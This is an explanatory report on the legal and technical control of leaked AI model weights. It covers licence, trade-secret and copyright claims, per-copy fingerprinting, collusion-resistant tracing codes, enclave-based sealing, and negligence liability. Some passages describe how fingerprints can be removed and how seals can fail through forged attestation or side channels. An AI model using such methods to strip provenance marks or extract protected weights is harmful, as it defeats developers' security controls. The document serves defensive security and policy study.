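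Developers have also shown little interest in enforcing their licences. According to Henderson and Lemley, almost all licences for open image generators prohibit making sexual images of people without their consent, yet no developer had sued any of the many users who did so. San Francisco's city attorney brought the lawsuit they cite.

Apache 2.0 has no restrictions on use and lets every holder redistribute the model, altered or not. Passing on a model under this licence cannot be a leak in the sense used here, because the developer has already given permission. At worst, the sender breaches the licence by omitting the required notices. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, advises companies that plan to share a fine-tuned version of a model to confirm that their licence permits redistribution of derivative weights.

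### WizardLM-2: a release Microsoft withdrew

On 15 April 2024 a team of Microsoft researchers announced a family of language models. According to WizardLM's *Introducing WizardLM-2*, the largest and smallest were already on Hugging Face under Apache 2.0, and a third, with 70 billion weights, was to follow under the Llama 2 licence.

Microsoft deleted the models within hours. In an apology quoted by Android Authority, the team said it had not released a model for months, did not know the new release process well, and had "accidentally missed" a required toxicity test. By then several people had downloaded the weights and re-uploaded them to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. Microsoft declined to comment to 404 Media. OctoAI, a hosting company, had also put the largest model on its own service, and described the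 withdrawal in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*.

Microsoft could stop offering the files, but its licence had already given everyone who downloaded them irrevocable permission to pass them on. Microsoft would have had difficulty arguing that researchers who skipped a mandatory test had no authority to license the model, because outsiders saw an announcement from the team's usual account and files on Microsoft's own page, and could not have known about an internal checklist. It is not known to have tried. Nobody outside Microsoft yet had permission to hold the 70-billion-weight model, so if an employee had uploaded it that week, the upload would have been a leak.

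### Trade-secret claims against the friend and the stranger

Trade-secret law can apply to people who have signed no contract. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 and the EU's directive of the same year have similar requirements. The information must be secret and have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Private weights fit this description well, and the law doesn't require a human author.

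Someone who acquires, uses or discloses a secret is liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that it came from a person who was breaking a duty of confidence. The friend in the insurance example knows that the engineer took the files from work, so the developer has a good claim against him. The stranger's liability depends on what was apparent at the time of the download. An unlabelled file on a model repository may look like any other release. A downloader will find it much harder to plead ignorance after the developer has publicly called the file a leak, as Mistral's chief executive did with Miqu.

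By that time, though, the secret may be gone, because the publicity that warns strangers also leads more of them to download the files. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner*, a California case about a program that defeated DVD encryption, Andrew Bunner had copied the program from elsewhere on the internet and posted it on his own site. In 2004 an appeals court overturned an order against him because the industry had not shown that its encryption method was still secret when it asked for the order. The court accepted that an obscure or brief posting need not destroy a secret. A developer that finds its weights on a little-known page and gets them removed within an hour may therefore keep its rights against later holders, but one that acts after the weights have circulated by torrent for a week probably will not. The insurer and the engineer remain liable either way, since a person who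 destroys a secret cannot rely on its destruction as a defence.

The law sets no limit on how many people can receive a trade secret before it loses protection. Data General, a computer maker, gave customers its design drawings on confidential terms so that they could maintain their machines. A competitor bought a machine from one of those customers, got the drawings with it and used them to build a rival product. In the 1970s a Delaware court protected the drawings even though many customers had copies, because Data General had taken adequate care to keep them secret and the competitor had notice of the restriction.

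By that standard, sharing with ten firms that have signed agreements and named readers should pose no difficulty, and sharing with a hundred might not either. LLaMA would have been a poor candidate even before its weights appeared on a torrent, because its licence had no confidentiality clause and gave thousands of researchers some freedom to distribute.

### Whether weights have copyright

Copyright would give the developer a claim against anyone who copied the weights without permission, even if the weights were no longer secret. Open licences also get their force from copyright. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court treated the conditions of an open-source software licence as limits on the copyright permission, so anyone who ignored them could be liable for infringement. If a work has no copyright, nobody needs permission to copy it, so the developer cannot stop copying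 by withdrawing permission.

Henderson and Lemley think copyright does not protect weights, for two reasons. First, the US Copyright Office requires a human author to have exercised "creative control" over a work, and it compares prompting an AI system to giving instructions to a commissioned artist. Henderson and Lemley apply the same comparison to training, where engineers choose the data and the method but an automated process sets each of the billions of numbers. Second, copyright does not cover procedures or methods of operation, and weights are in effect a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

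Courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though people can't readily read it. A developer could argue that weights deserve the same protection. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas weights have no human-written original.

They are also pessimistic about ways round the problem. A developer might call the weights a compilation of its training data, but American law protects only a creative selection, and "everything available for scraping" is not one. Copyright probably does protect the software that runs a model, but users can easily switch to another program. A developer could train its model to memorise text that it owns and then claim that the weights contain a copy, but that would mean adopting the argument that writers and artists are using against AI companies.

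*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reported in August that courts had still not settled the question, and also considered copyright in weights unlikely. The most relevant ruling is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, in which a federal appeals court held that a work made autonomously by an AI system cannot have copyright because it has no human author. The Supreme Court declined to review it in March 2026. The ruling supports the argument about authorship, but Stephen Thaler had named his machine as the sole author. A developer would name its engineers and point to thousands of decisions about data, architecture and fine-tuning. That might persuade a court that humans were involved, but it would not answer the argument about function.

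*Shadow Derivatives* (McCabe, 2026) also regards weights as functional, but argues that companies have gained exclusive control over what their models learn even without copyright. The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights* concludes that contract drafting is the last real defence. Both points hold while a developer and its chosen customers have the only copies, but neither helps against someone who has the files but no contract with the developer.

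The owners of the training material may have a better claim against an uploader than the developer does. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* contrasts a Munich judgment against OpenAI over song lyrics with a British one in favour of Stability AI. The courts disagreed about whether a model's weights can themselves be an infringing copy of works used in training. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) explains that if the law treats a model as containing a copy of a song, every new copy of the model copies the song too. An uploader could then owe damages to the songwriter, and a court could order the files destroyed, even if the developer had no copyright of its own.

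### Why takedown notices work anyway

Hosting sites remove weights without waiting for courts to decide who owns them. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a site that stores users' files avoids liability for their infringements if, among other conditions, it promptly removes material after receiving a valid notice. The notice must identify the work and the file, and the sender must declare a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised. The site doesn't have to judge whether the work qualifies for copyright. Refusing could expose it to a lawsuit, while complying takes little effort, which helps explain why GitHub took down 403 repositories after one notice about LLaMA.

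The uploader can send a counter-notice. The site then restores the file after 10 to 14 business days unless the developer sues, and a lawsuit would test whether copyright protects weights. But a counter-notice must give the sender's name and address and accept a court's jurisdiction, and an employee who uploaded a customer's private copy is unlikely to agree to that. The Act penalises people who knowingly misrepresent that material is infringing, but while the law remains unsettled, this does not cover a developer that sincerely believes it owns its weights.

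In the EU, notices can rest on other rights because the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to accept reports of any illegal content. That is broad enough to include an unlawfully disclosed trade secret. In either system, a notice is most useful in the first hours, when removing one file may still keep the weights from spreading and so preserve the trade-secret claim.

### How often licence terms reach the next holder

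Flow-down clauses depend on every holder passing the terms on. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) measured how often that happens with three simple licences (MIT, Apache 2.0 and BSD), which mainly require people to keep the licence text and copyright notice.

The researchers began with the 1.9 million models listed on Hugging Face in August 2025 and kept those with at least one "like", along with the models they were based on. They identified the training datasets and searched GitHub for Python programs that loaded the models. This gave them 124,278 chains from dataset to model to application, covering 6,664 models and 28,516 applications. They then scanned the files for licence texts and copyright notices.

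Most of the model repositories (93.4%) had no licence file. Many named a licence on the model's description page, but of the 4,077 models labelled with one of the three licences, only 4.2% included the full licence text and 3.2% included both the text and a copyright notice. Large organisations did no better; seven of 462 models and datasets from 15 of the most-followed organisations had both the text and the notice.

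In the second part of the audit, Jewitt and colleagues followed 2,104 links to applications from only those models with complete paperwork. The application kept the model's notice in 121 cases, or 5.75%. Models kept the notices of their datasets more often, in 16 of 58 cases.

The 5.75% is not a rate of licence violations, because a program that loads a model by name usually fetches the weights from Hugging Face when it runs, so its author may never distribute a copy and may not have to give notice. The missing licence files are stronger evidence of violations, because those repositories do distribute weights, though anyone who sees the label "Apache 2.0" can look up the standard text. A missing text matters more for a custom licence, whose obligations are harder to guess from its name.

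Jewitt and colleagues did not study Llama or RAIL licences, whose users may be more careful because the terms are stricter. But even if most holders pass the terms on, the terms can be lost over several transfers. If each holder passes them on with probability q, they survive n transfers with probability q^n. At 90% per transfer, the terms reach the fifth new holder 59% of the time, and at 50%, only 3% of the time. Once one holder leaves out the licence text, later holders have no terms to accept and less reason to suspect that an earlier holder broke a promise. This weakens both the contract claim and the trade-secret claim against them.

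Attribution can be missing from prominent products too. In March 2026 the coding company Cursor launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. An independent developer discovered the connection within hours, according to *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code* (Yuskeselieva, 2026).

Jewitt and colleagues warn that someone who redistributes a model without the required notices may lose the licence's protection and be subject to ordinary copyright, under which only the owner may copy the work. This risk exists only if copyright covers the weights. If Henderson and Lemley are right to doubt this, someone who omits a notice faces little legal risk, and the developer has little power to make people include one.

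Legislators have nevertheless used flow-down terms. Under California's AI Transparency Act, a covered developer that licenses a generative system to others must require them by contract to keep the system able to label its output as AI-generated. If the developer learns that a licensee has removed that ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. The duty to stop comes from the statute, so it does not depend on copyright in the weights. But it applies only to licensees, not to someone who has an unauthorised copy and never held a licence.

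### Recording assent at download: Apertus 1.5

A developer can at least make sure the first holder has seen the terms. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Swiss project led by ETH Zurich, EPFL and the national supercomputing centre did this with its Apertus 1.5 models. The weights are under Apache 2.0, but users must accept an acceptable-use policy before downloading them from the project's Hugging Face page, and the site records their acceptance. The project also uses this gated access to send updates to people who run the models. The paper does not claim that these arrangements are legally sufficient.

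The record would help to prove that a particular downloader knew the policy. It has no effect on the next holder, because Apache 2.0 lets the downloader put the same files on another site without a gate. The policy may bind even the first holder only weakly. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* notes that traditional open-source licences cannot restrict fields of use, and that they often override use policies attached to them. Besides setting the policy, the project removed the refusals from versions of the models before release, tested what those versions could do, and gave outside evaluators access to them.

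## Tracing a published copy and sealing weights on the customer's machines

A ban on redistribution is of little use if the developer cannot tell which recipient broke it, and a contract cannot block an upload. To identify the source of a leak, developers can give each recipient a slightly different copy, so that a published file can be traced to one of them. To prevent uploads, they can use a sealed deployment, in which the customer runs the model but cannot read the files.

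### Marking each copy

Some fingerprints identify a model but not who received the copy. Tang, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, compute one from the way a model's internal numbers change from layer to layer. They report that it survives fine-tuning, quantisation and merging (combining the weights of two models). A developer could use it to show that a suspicious file came from its model, but every recipient's copy would give the same result. To trace the file to a recipient, the developer has to make each copy different before handing it over.

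The developer can make each recipient's copy different by changing the weights themselves. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses the table in which a language model stores a row of numbers for each token. The developer picks 50 rows and assigns each recipient a secret key, which is a way of shuffling the numbers in those rows. It then adjusts a few numbers per row so that multiplying the shuffled rows by a certain matrix gives almost zero. That matrix is also derived from the model and stays nearly the same if someone reorders or rescales the weights. To find whose copy was published, the developer repeats the multiplication with each recipient's key and looks for the one that gives results near zero.

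This method requires the files. If someone runs the model as an online service, the developer can only send it prompts, so the mark has to be in the model's behaviour. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) fine-tune the model to give particular responses to secret prompts. The prompts are ordinary English sentences, because a host could easily filter out gibberish. To choose a response, the researchers rank the possible next tokens, skip the most likely ones that together have 80% of the probability, and pick one of the next three at random. The resulting responses are sensible but uncommon, and the original model gave these tokens an average probability of 1.4%. Since the model needs to change so little, they could add 24,576 prompt-response pairs to a Llama model with 8 billion weights without much loss of ability.

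A dishonest host that learns a secret prompt can block it. The developer therefore has to assume that each prompt works only once, and so needs a large supply of them.

Fine-tuning a separate version of a model for every recipient takes a lot of computation. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) describes a way to avoid this in models that send each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. The developer gives each recipient a codeword, such as 31020501, and trains one small weight change for each possible symbol at each position. Eight positions with six possible symbols need only 48 changes, which the developer can combine into about 1.7 million different copies. To read a symbol, the developer enters the secret trigger for its position and checks which experts the model uses. Someone without the model's weight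 files can look for the effect on the probabilities of the next token instead. Liu and colleagues identified the right recipient in up to 100% of tests with the files and at least 98.8% without them.

### A code for eight recipients

Suppose a developer has eight recipients and can hide digits that are either 0 or 1. Three digits are enough to tell the copies apart:

| A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
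|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |

If the published copy contains the code 101, the developer accuses customer F. But fine-tuning or quantisation may damage a digit, and if the last one now reads 0, the developer accuses customer E instead. If each digit has a 5% chance of being misread, the developer gets the three-digit code wrong 14% of the time. Storing every digit five times and taking the majority lowers this to 0.35%.

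The developer can name a recipient who did not publish the weights (a false accusation) or fail to name one who did (a false clearance). The three-digit code is prone to false accusations because every possible reading is assigned to a recipient. Even an unmarked file leaked from the developer's own offices would seem to come from one of the eight recipients.

Longer codes let the developer demand a close match before it accuses anyone. Suppose each recipient gets 30 random digits and the developer misreads 10% of them. If it accuses everyone whose code matches at least 25 digits, it has about a 0.1% chance of accusing any of the seven innocent recipients and a 7.3% chance of missing the guilty one. If it requires only 22 matches, the chance of a false accusation rises to 5.5% and the chance of missing the guilty recipient falls to 0.2%. Doubling the code to 60 digits and requiring 44 matches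 brings both chances below 0.2%. A developer that intends to sue should prefer the stricter threshold, but the looser one is acceptable for deciding whom to question.

### Recipients who compare copies

These figures assume that one recipient acts alone. If B and C compare their copies, they find that 001 and 010 differ in the last two digits. They can then publish a copy that reads 000 or 011, which leads the developer to accuse A or D. They could also average the two sets of weights, which blurs the digits that differ. Guo and colleagues try to hide the marks from recipients who compare copies by adding noise elsewhere in the table, so that a difference between two copies is not always part of a mark.

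A developer can also choose codes that still point to a guilty recipient after such a comparison. These codes depend on the "marking assumption": colluders can find and change only the digits on which their copies differ. The Boneh-Shaw code, which *Robust Fingerprint of Location Trajectories Under Differential Privacy* (2022) illustrates with four users, exploits this. For eight recipients it has seven blocks, and all the digits in a block are the same. In this table each 0 or 1 stands for a block of 100 digits:

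| Recipient | Code | Recipient | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1111111 | E | 0000111 |
| B | 0111111 | F | 0000011 |
| C | 0011111 | G | 0000001 |
| D | 0001111 | H | 0000000 |

The developer scatters the 700 digits through the model in a secret order. If C and F collude, they can see the 300 digits in blocks three to five, where their codes differ, but not which block each digit belongs to. If they set a random half of these digits to 1, the developer sorts the digits back into blocks and counts about 0, 0, 50, 50, 50, 100 and 100 ones. The jump between the second and third blocks points to C, and the jump between the fifth and sixth points to F. Only D's code changes between the third and fourth blocks, so the lack of a jump there protects D. This protection requires 700 digits instead of three.

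Because the Boneh-Shaw code needs another block for every recipient, it suits small groups. Codes based on the work of the mathematician Gábor Tardos grow much more slowly as recipients are added. For each position, the developer secretly picks a probability p, then gives each recipient a 1 with probability p and a 0 otherwise. The developer then scores every recipient against the published copy, and a match on a rare digit counts for more. With p = 0.1, a recipient's 1 is worth 3 points and a 0 is worth 0.33. The recipient gains those points if the digit matches the published copy and loses them if it doesn't. Innocent recipients score zero on average, while colluders tend to accumulate points.

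Laarhoven and de Weger (2011), in *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes*, proved that this works with a code of length

23.79 × c² × ln(n/ε)

where n is the number of recipients, c is the largest number of colluders, and ε is the acceptable chance of accusing anyone innocent. For eight recipients, two colluders and a chance of 0.1%, the code needs about 855 digits. A thousand recipients would need only about 1,315, but allowing for four colluders among the original eight would take about 3,420. The proof guarantees that the developer will very probably catch at least one colluder, not all of them.

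Nasery and colleagues apply a similar idea to secret prompts by giving each prompt to a random 24.3% of the copies. In tests with 2,048 copies and three colluders, they nearly always identified a colluder once they had more than 2,048 prompts in total, or about 500 per copy. On average, about 29 of those prompts are in all three colluders' copies. All three copies give the same secret response to these prompts, so comparing their responses reveals nothing unusual.

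Russinovich and Salem (2024), in *Hey, That's My Model!*, instead make every pair of copies share at least two fingerprints. By their count, n copies need at least n(n − 1) fingerprints, which is 56 for eight copies and 999,000 for a thousand. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a third approach, which is to build image models whose copies stop working when someone combines them.

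### What the marks survive

People who download a leaked model usually compress it, train it further or merge it with another, often without knowing it is marked. Two teams measured how well language-model fingerprints survive such changes. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt2Fingerprint*, trained a program that turns a written description of a trigger and its response into the weight changes needed to make a model respond that way. They tested it on 15 models with up to 7 billion weights.

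| Change to the model | What survived | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation to 8 bits | 94% to 100% of 300 fingerprints, depending on the model | Chen and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning | Fingerprints in 146 of 150 copies | Chen and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning | 77% of 1,024 secret responses; over 60% of 8,192 | Nasery and colleagues |
| Merging in equal parts with an unmarked model | 61% to 74% of 1,024 secret responses | Nasery and colleagues |
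| Merging with the marked model as one-fifth | 4% to 12% of 1,024 secret responses | Nasery and colleagues |

The two teams' percentages are not directly comparable because they used different criteria. Nasery and colleagues required the exact secret response, while Chen and colleagues counted a fingerprint as working if the trigger made the model's answers significantly more similar to the intended one. Such similarity is good evidence that a fingerprint exists, but if the secret response is a customer number, an almost correct answer could identify the wrong recipient. Chen and colleagues also did not test merging or the 4-bit quantisation commonly used by people who run large models at home.

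Nasery and colleagues' results show that a developer can identify its model even if some of the secret responses are lost. If it tries 100 secret prompts on a suspect model and gets 60 of the secret responses, the chance of this happening with an unmarked model is less than one in a million by their formula. The developer can also make more responses survive fine-tuning by using fewer safeguards against damage to the model's abilities. This raised the share that survived from 77% to 97% of 1,024 responses, but the model scored about three points lower on standard tests.

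Other designs may survive merging better. *KinGuard* (2026) reports that four kinds of merging quickly erased two older types of fingerprint but left its own with success rates near 100%.

A fingerprint survives ordinary changes to a model more easily than it survives a deliberate attack. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) completely bypassed ten recent fingerprinting schemes while keeping the models useful. Liu and colleagues say their newer marks resist removal, but they designed the attacks themselves. For now, tracing is most likely to catch people who make no serious effort to hide where a file came from, as was probably the case with the employee who uploaded Miqu.

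Even a perfect reading of the code shows only which copy was published, not who was responsible. A thief may have taken the file from the recipient's servers, or a contractor may have uploaded it. The recipient can also point out that the developer knows every code and could have made or lost an identical copy itself. The developer's case is stronger if it lodged the list of codes with an independent party before delivery and deleted its own version of each marked copy afterwards. Giving every authorised reader at a firm a different copy would narrow the search, but the developer would have more copies to manage.

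### How a seal works

Sealing depends on a protected area inside a processor, called an enclave or trusted execution environment. The machine's owner cannot read the memory in this area, even with full administrator rights. The processor can sign a report on which program is running there, a process called attestation. A service called a key broker checks the report before it releases the key that decrypts the weights.

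Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) and NVIDIA's reference architecture for proprietary models describe much the same sequence. (Pattern Labs is an AI security company.) With some details from OPAQUE, a company that specialises in this kind of computing, it goes as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends them to the customer, who can store and copy the files but cannot read them.
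2. The customer starts an approved program inside the enclave. The hardware computes a hash of the program, a short string that changes if anyone alters the code.
3. The program asks the broker for the key, and the broker replies with a challenge that is valid only once. The hardware signs a report containing the hash, the challenge and a new public key whose private half never leaves the enclave.
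4. The broker checks that the signature comes from genuine hardware, that the manufacturer has not revoked it, that the challenge is the current one, and that the hash belongs to an approved program.
5. If everything matches, the broker locks the key to the weights with the enclave's public key, so only that enclave can open it.
6. The program decrypts the weights in protected memory and runs the model.
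7. When the program restarts, it has to ask again, and the broker can refuse.

The challenge stops the customer from reusing an old report, and the new public key stops anyone else on the machine from intercepting the answer. In NVIDIA's design, the seal also keeps the developer from seeing the customer's prompts or the model's responses.

A developer that cannot see prompts cannot watch for abuse as it can through an API. It could build a filter into the approved program, but the customer would reasonably want to inspect the program first. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that all parties be able to audit the source code. They also recommend a build process that always produces the same file from the same source code, so that each side can compile the program itself and check that it matches the one in use.

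### Who holds the keys

Sealing the weights protects them only if the broker that releases the key can be trusted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if anyone but the developer controls the broker, and only software rules protect it, that party could release the key to itself. Running the broker on the developer's machines avoids this, but the customer's installation then needs a connection to the developer, which an isolated government network may not allow.

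The broker can also run inside an enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that RAND's top two security levels, which are for models that state-backed thieves might want, in effect require this. This setup is harder to build because some enclaves have no permanent storage for a key.

A developer has to plan ahead to withdraw access quickly, because an enclave that is already running has the key in its memory and the broker's refusal takes effect only at the next request. To cut off a customer within a day, the developer could approve only programs that request the key again every day and shut down if the broker refuses.

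The developer also has to stop approving old versions of the program. If it finds a flaw in one version but leaves that version on the approved list, a customer can start it, get the key and exploit the flaw to extract the weights.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, OPAQUE published an open standard for these checks, the Weight Custody Manifest. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a developer signs a list of conditions, and the weights stay encrypted until the customer's equipment proves that it meets them. The developer can withdraw access if the conditions change. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, said that the standard "protects the model from the customer", whereas existing products protect the customer from the model. A shared format would save each developer and customer from designing their own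 system.

OPAQUE released the standard as a preview for developers and says it ran the key exchange on an NVIDIA H100 chip and on AMD and Intel servers. The public demonstration proves much less, because it runs the broker and the customer's program in one ordinary process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 tests also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the graphics chip. If they pass, the logic works as written, but a developer still has to test the machines that will hold its weights.

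Other companies are building similar systems. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes a way to deliver encrypted weights in the standard packages companies use for cloud software, but Red Hat presented it as exploratory work, not a supported product.

### How a seal can fail

The customer has the machine in its own building, perhaps for years, so an attacker there has far more opportunity than one who can reach it only over a network. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list attacks that read memory chips directly and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from effects such as timing. Pogorelec points to the worst case, in which someone extracts the signing key from a processor and the broker cannot distinguish a forged report from a real one. The broker would then send the decryption key to an ordinary computer, where the attacker could decrypt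 and copy the weights. Manufacturers can revoke a stolen signing key, but only after somebody notices the theft, and by then the weights may be public.

The accelerator, the chip that runs the model, also has to support sealing. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips can receive encrypted weights and decrypt them in protected memory. If an accelerator lacks this feature, the main processor has to send it the weights unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe ways to restrict access to the connection between the two, but they call this approach "not airtight". Their analysis also excludes the links between accelerators, although a large model needs more than one.

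A seal does not correct mistakes in the approved program. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* lists application flaws as a risk its design does not cover. If the program has a bug that lets a user read its memory, attestation will still correctly confirm that the faulty program is running. A seal also does not protect the developer's own unencrypted backups.

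The encrypted files also remain a risk after the contract ends, because someone can keep them until they find the key or break the encryption. A developer can limit the damage by using a different key for each customer, so that one stolen key does not open every copy. It can also put a unique fingerprint in each sealed copy, so that it can trace leaked weights to the installation they came from.

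### What this means for responsibility

After a copy of the weights is published, tracing lets the developer question one recipient instead of thousands and provides evidence for enforcing the penalties in that recipient's contract. It also protects innocent recipients from suspicion.

Sealing can prevent publication altogether, and it changes who is likely to be at fault if the weights still leak. One careless employee of the customer can publish a plain copy, but a leak from a sealed copy is more likely to come from a flaw in the approved program, the broker or the hardware, which the developer and its suppliers chose. The exception is a leak caused by a customer attacking the seal, which would almost certainly be deliberate.

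As marking copies and sealing weights become practical, developers will find it harder to justify doing neither, though how much that matters in court depends on the legal standard of care. Cost is already a weak excuse for not marking copies. Chen and colleagues trained their fingerprint generator in 25 to 120 hours on a single graphics card, and it can then produce a new fingerprint almost at once. Sealing is less mature, and it does not suit a researcher who has to examine or alter the weights. But a developer that gives an unsealed copy to a bank that only runs the model should be able to explain why a sealed one would not have worked.

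## Who is liable for harm after a recipient publishes the weights

Sealing and marking copies may be prudent, but a developer that does neither is not automatically liable to people harmed by a leaked copy. In a shorter version of the insurance example, a developer gives an insurance company an unsealed, unmarked copy, and an engineer there uploads it to a public repository. A stranger removes the safeguards and uses the model to impersonate a retired teacher's bank. The teacher sends him $400,000 and he disappears, so she sues the developer, the insurer and the engineer.

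No court appears to have ruled on harm from weights that a recipient published. In the United States the teacher would rely on ordinary negligence law, which is mostly made by state judges. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that no American law protects software in general from such claims, although Section 230, a federal statute, shields website owners from liability for what their users post. Section 230 may well protect the repository.

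The teacher has to prove that a defendant owed her a duty of care, broke it and caused her loss, and that the loss is of a kind the defendant should answer for. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, summarises these rules in its Restatements. Courts often follow them but don't have to.

### The duty of care and the problem of lost money

Under section 7 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has a duty to take reasonable care, even without a contract with the victim. An article on the legal website Lawfare applies this rule to AI developers, who may have to pay for injuries and property damage if they are negligent in "developing, storing, or releasing" their systems.

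The teacher, however, lost only money. The Restatement's volume on economic harm recognises no general duty to avoid carelessly causing purely financial loss, partly because one mistake could otherwise make a defendant liable to an unlimited number of people. In *Huggins v. Citibank* (2003), an impostor got credit cards in another man's name. South Carolina's supreme court held that the banks owed the victim no duty because he was not their customer.

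Some courts are more generous to plaintiffs. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), thieves stole the personal data of a hospital group's 62,000 employees and filed false tax returns in their names. Pennsylvania's supreme court held that the employer had a duty to protect the data, even though the losses were financial. But the employer had collected the data from the people who sued. Neither the developer nor the insurer had ever dealt with the teacher, so in many states she would probably lose at this first step.

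Someone with a physical injury would have a better claim than the teacher. Suppose the stranger also uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient is injured because the staff cannot see her records. The patient can rely on the general duty, while the teacher's claim can proceed only if the court makes an exception.

### How much care is enough

A defendant breaks the duty by taking less care than a reasonable person would. Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose and sank with nobody on board to look after it. A precaution is due if

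B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L its size. When a precaution only reduces the probability, P stands for the reduction. Juries rarely do this calculation, but section 3 of the Third Restatement lists the same factors.

Suppose that reducing a thousand recipients to ten would cut the yearly chance of publication from 63% to 1%, as in the earlier calculation, and that publication would cause $10 million of added harm. The reduction prevents expected harm of

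(0.63 − 0.01) × $10 million = $6.2 million

The developer should therefore cut the 990 copies if doing so costs less than $6.2 million, counting both its own lost profit and what the excluded customers lose. That averages about $6,300 per copy. An insurer that gets $50,000 more value from a plain copy than from an API should keep its copy, but an applicant who gets $500 more should not have received one.

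A cheaper precaution can make a drastic one unnecessary. If sealing the thousand copies costs $2 million and lowers the chance of publication to 5%, it prevents $5.8 million of expected harm, so due care requires it. Removing recipients after that could prevent at most another $500,000 of expected harm, so the developer could reasonably keep most of its customers.

Common practice in the industry is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, though few tugs carried them. Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. A developer could not defend giving a customer an unsealed copy of the weights merely by showing that its rivals do the same, but it could argue that sealing was too immature or expensive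 for that customer.

The insurer's breach may be easier to prove. It could have limited access to five engineers, blocked large uploads and checked its logs at little cost. If it took these precautions and a trusted employee still bypassed them, it was probably not negligent. The engineer has no such argument, because he deliberately put a private file where anyone could download it. However, he is also the defendant least able to pay $400,000.

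### How much harm publication adds

The $10 million in the example must be harm that would not have happened without the publication. If an equally capable open model already exists, most fraudsters can use that instead, and the leak may add very little harm. A developer can therefore justify looser precautions for an ordinary model than for one with unusual abilities.

A model's lead over open models also limits how long a leak adds much harm. Suppose a model is twelve months ahead, and a public copy would add $1 million of harm a month until open models catch up. Publishing the weights on the first day would add $12 million of harm, and publishing them after nine months would add $3 million. Averaging over the possible dates, and allowing for the chance that nobody publishes, gives an expected harm of about $4.4 million with a thousand recipients and $60,000 with ten. Cutting the number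 of recipients from a thousand to ten now reduces the expected harm by about $4.4 million.

With a lead of only three months, the same reduction is worth about $340,000. The value falls so sharply because a shorter lead leaves less time both for a leak to happen and for it to do damage.

These figures are based on the assumption that open models catch up in every respect, which may not happen if their developers deliberately leave out knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. A leaked model with that knowledge could remain the most dangerous one available for years, even after open models overtake it on general tests. A developer should measure its lead separately for each dangerous ability.

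### Proving that the leaked model mattered

Under section 26 of the Third Restatement, conduct is a factual cause of harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. The engineer could not have uploaded the file if the developer had never handed it over, so the teacher can easily show that the handover led to the upload. She must then show that the stranger probably used this model. Fingerprints can identify a model that someone can examine or query, but she has only the messages he sent her.

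The victim must also show that the fraudster would probably not have defrauded her with another model. Suppose criminals would have committed 100 similar frauds with open models, and the leak raises the number to 110, all committed with the leaked model. The leak caused ten frauds, but each victim has only about a 9% chance of being one of the ten. The usual standard of proof is more than 50%, so all 110 victims would lose on those figures alone.

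If the leak had raised the number of victims from 100 to 250, the chance that it caused any one victim's loss would be 60%. All 250 could win, including the 100 whom criminals would have defrauded anyway. A developer can therefore pay nothing for a leak that adds a little harm, and pay for more harm than the leak caused when it adds a lot.

### When a wrongdoer breaks the chain

The developer will argue that it should not have to pay for a criminal's decision to take the teacher's money. A superseding cause is an act that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. Under section 448 of the older Restatement (Second) of Torts, a third party's crime is a superseding cause unless the defendant should have realised that it was creating an opportunity for such a crime and that someone might take it. Under section 449, a third party's act does not excuse the defendant if the likelihood of that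 act is one of the hazards that made the defendant's conduct negligent.

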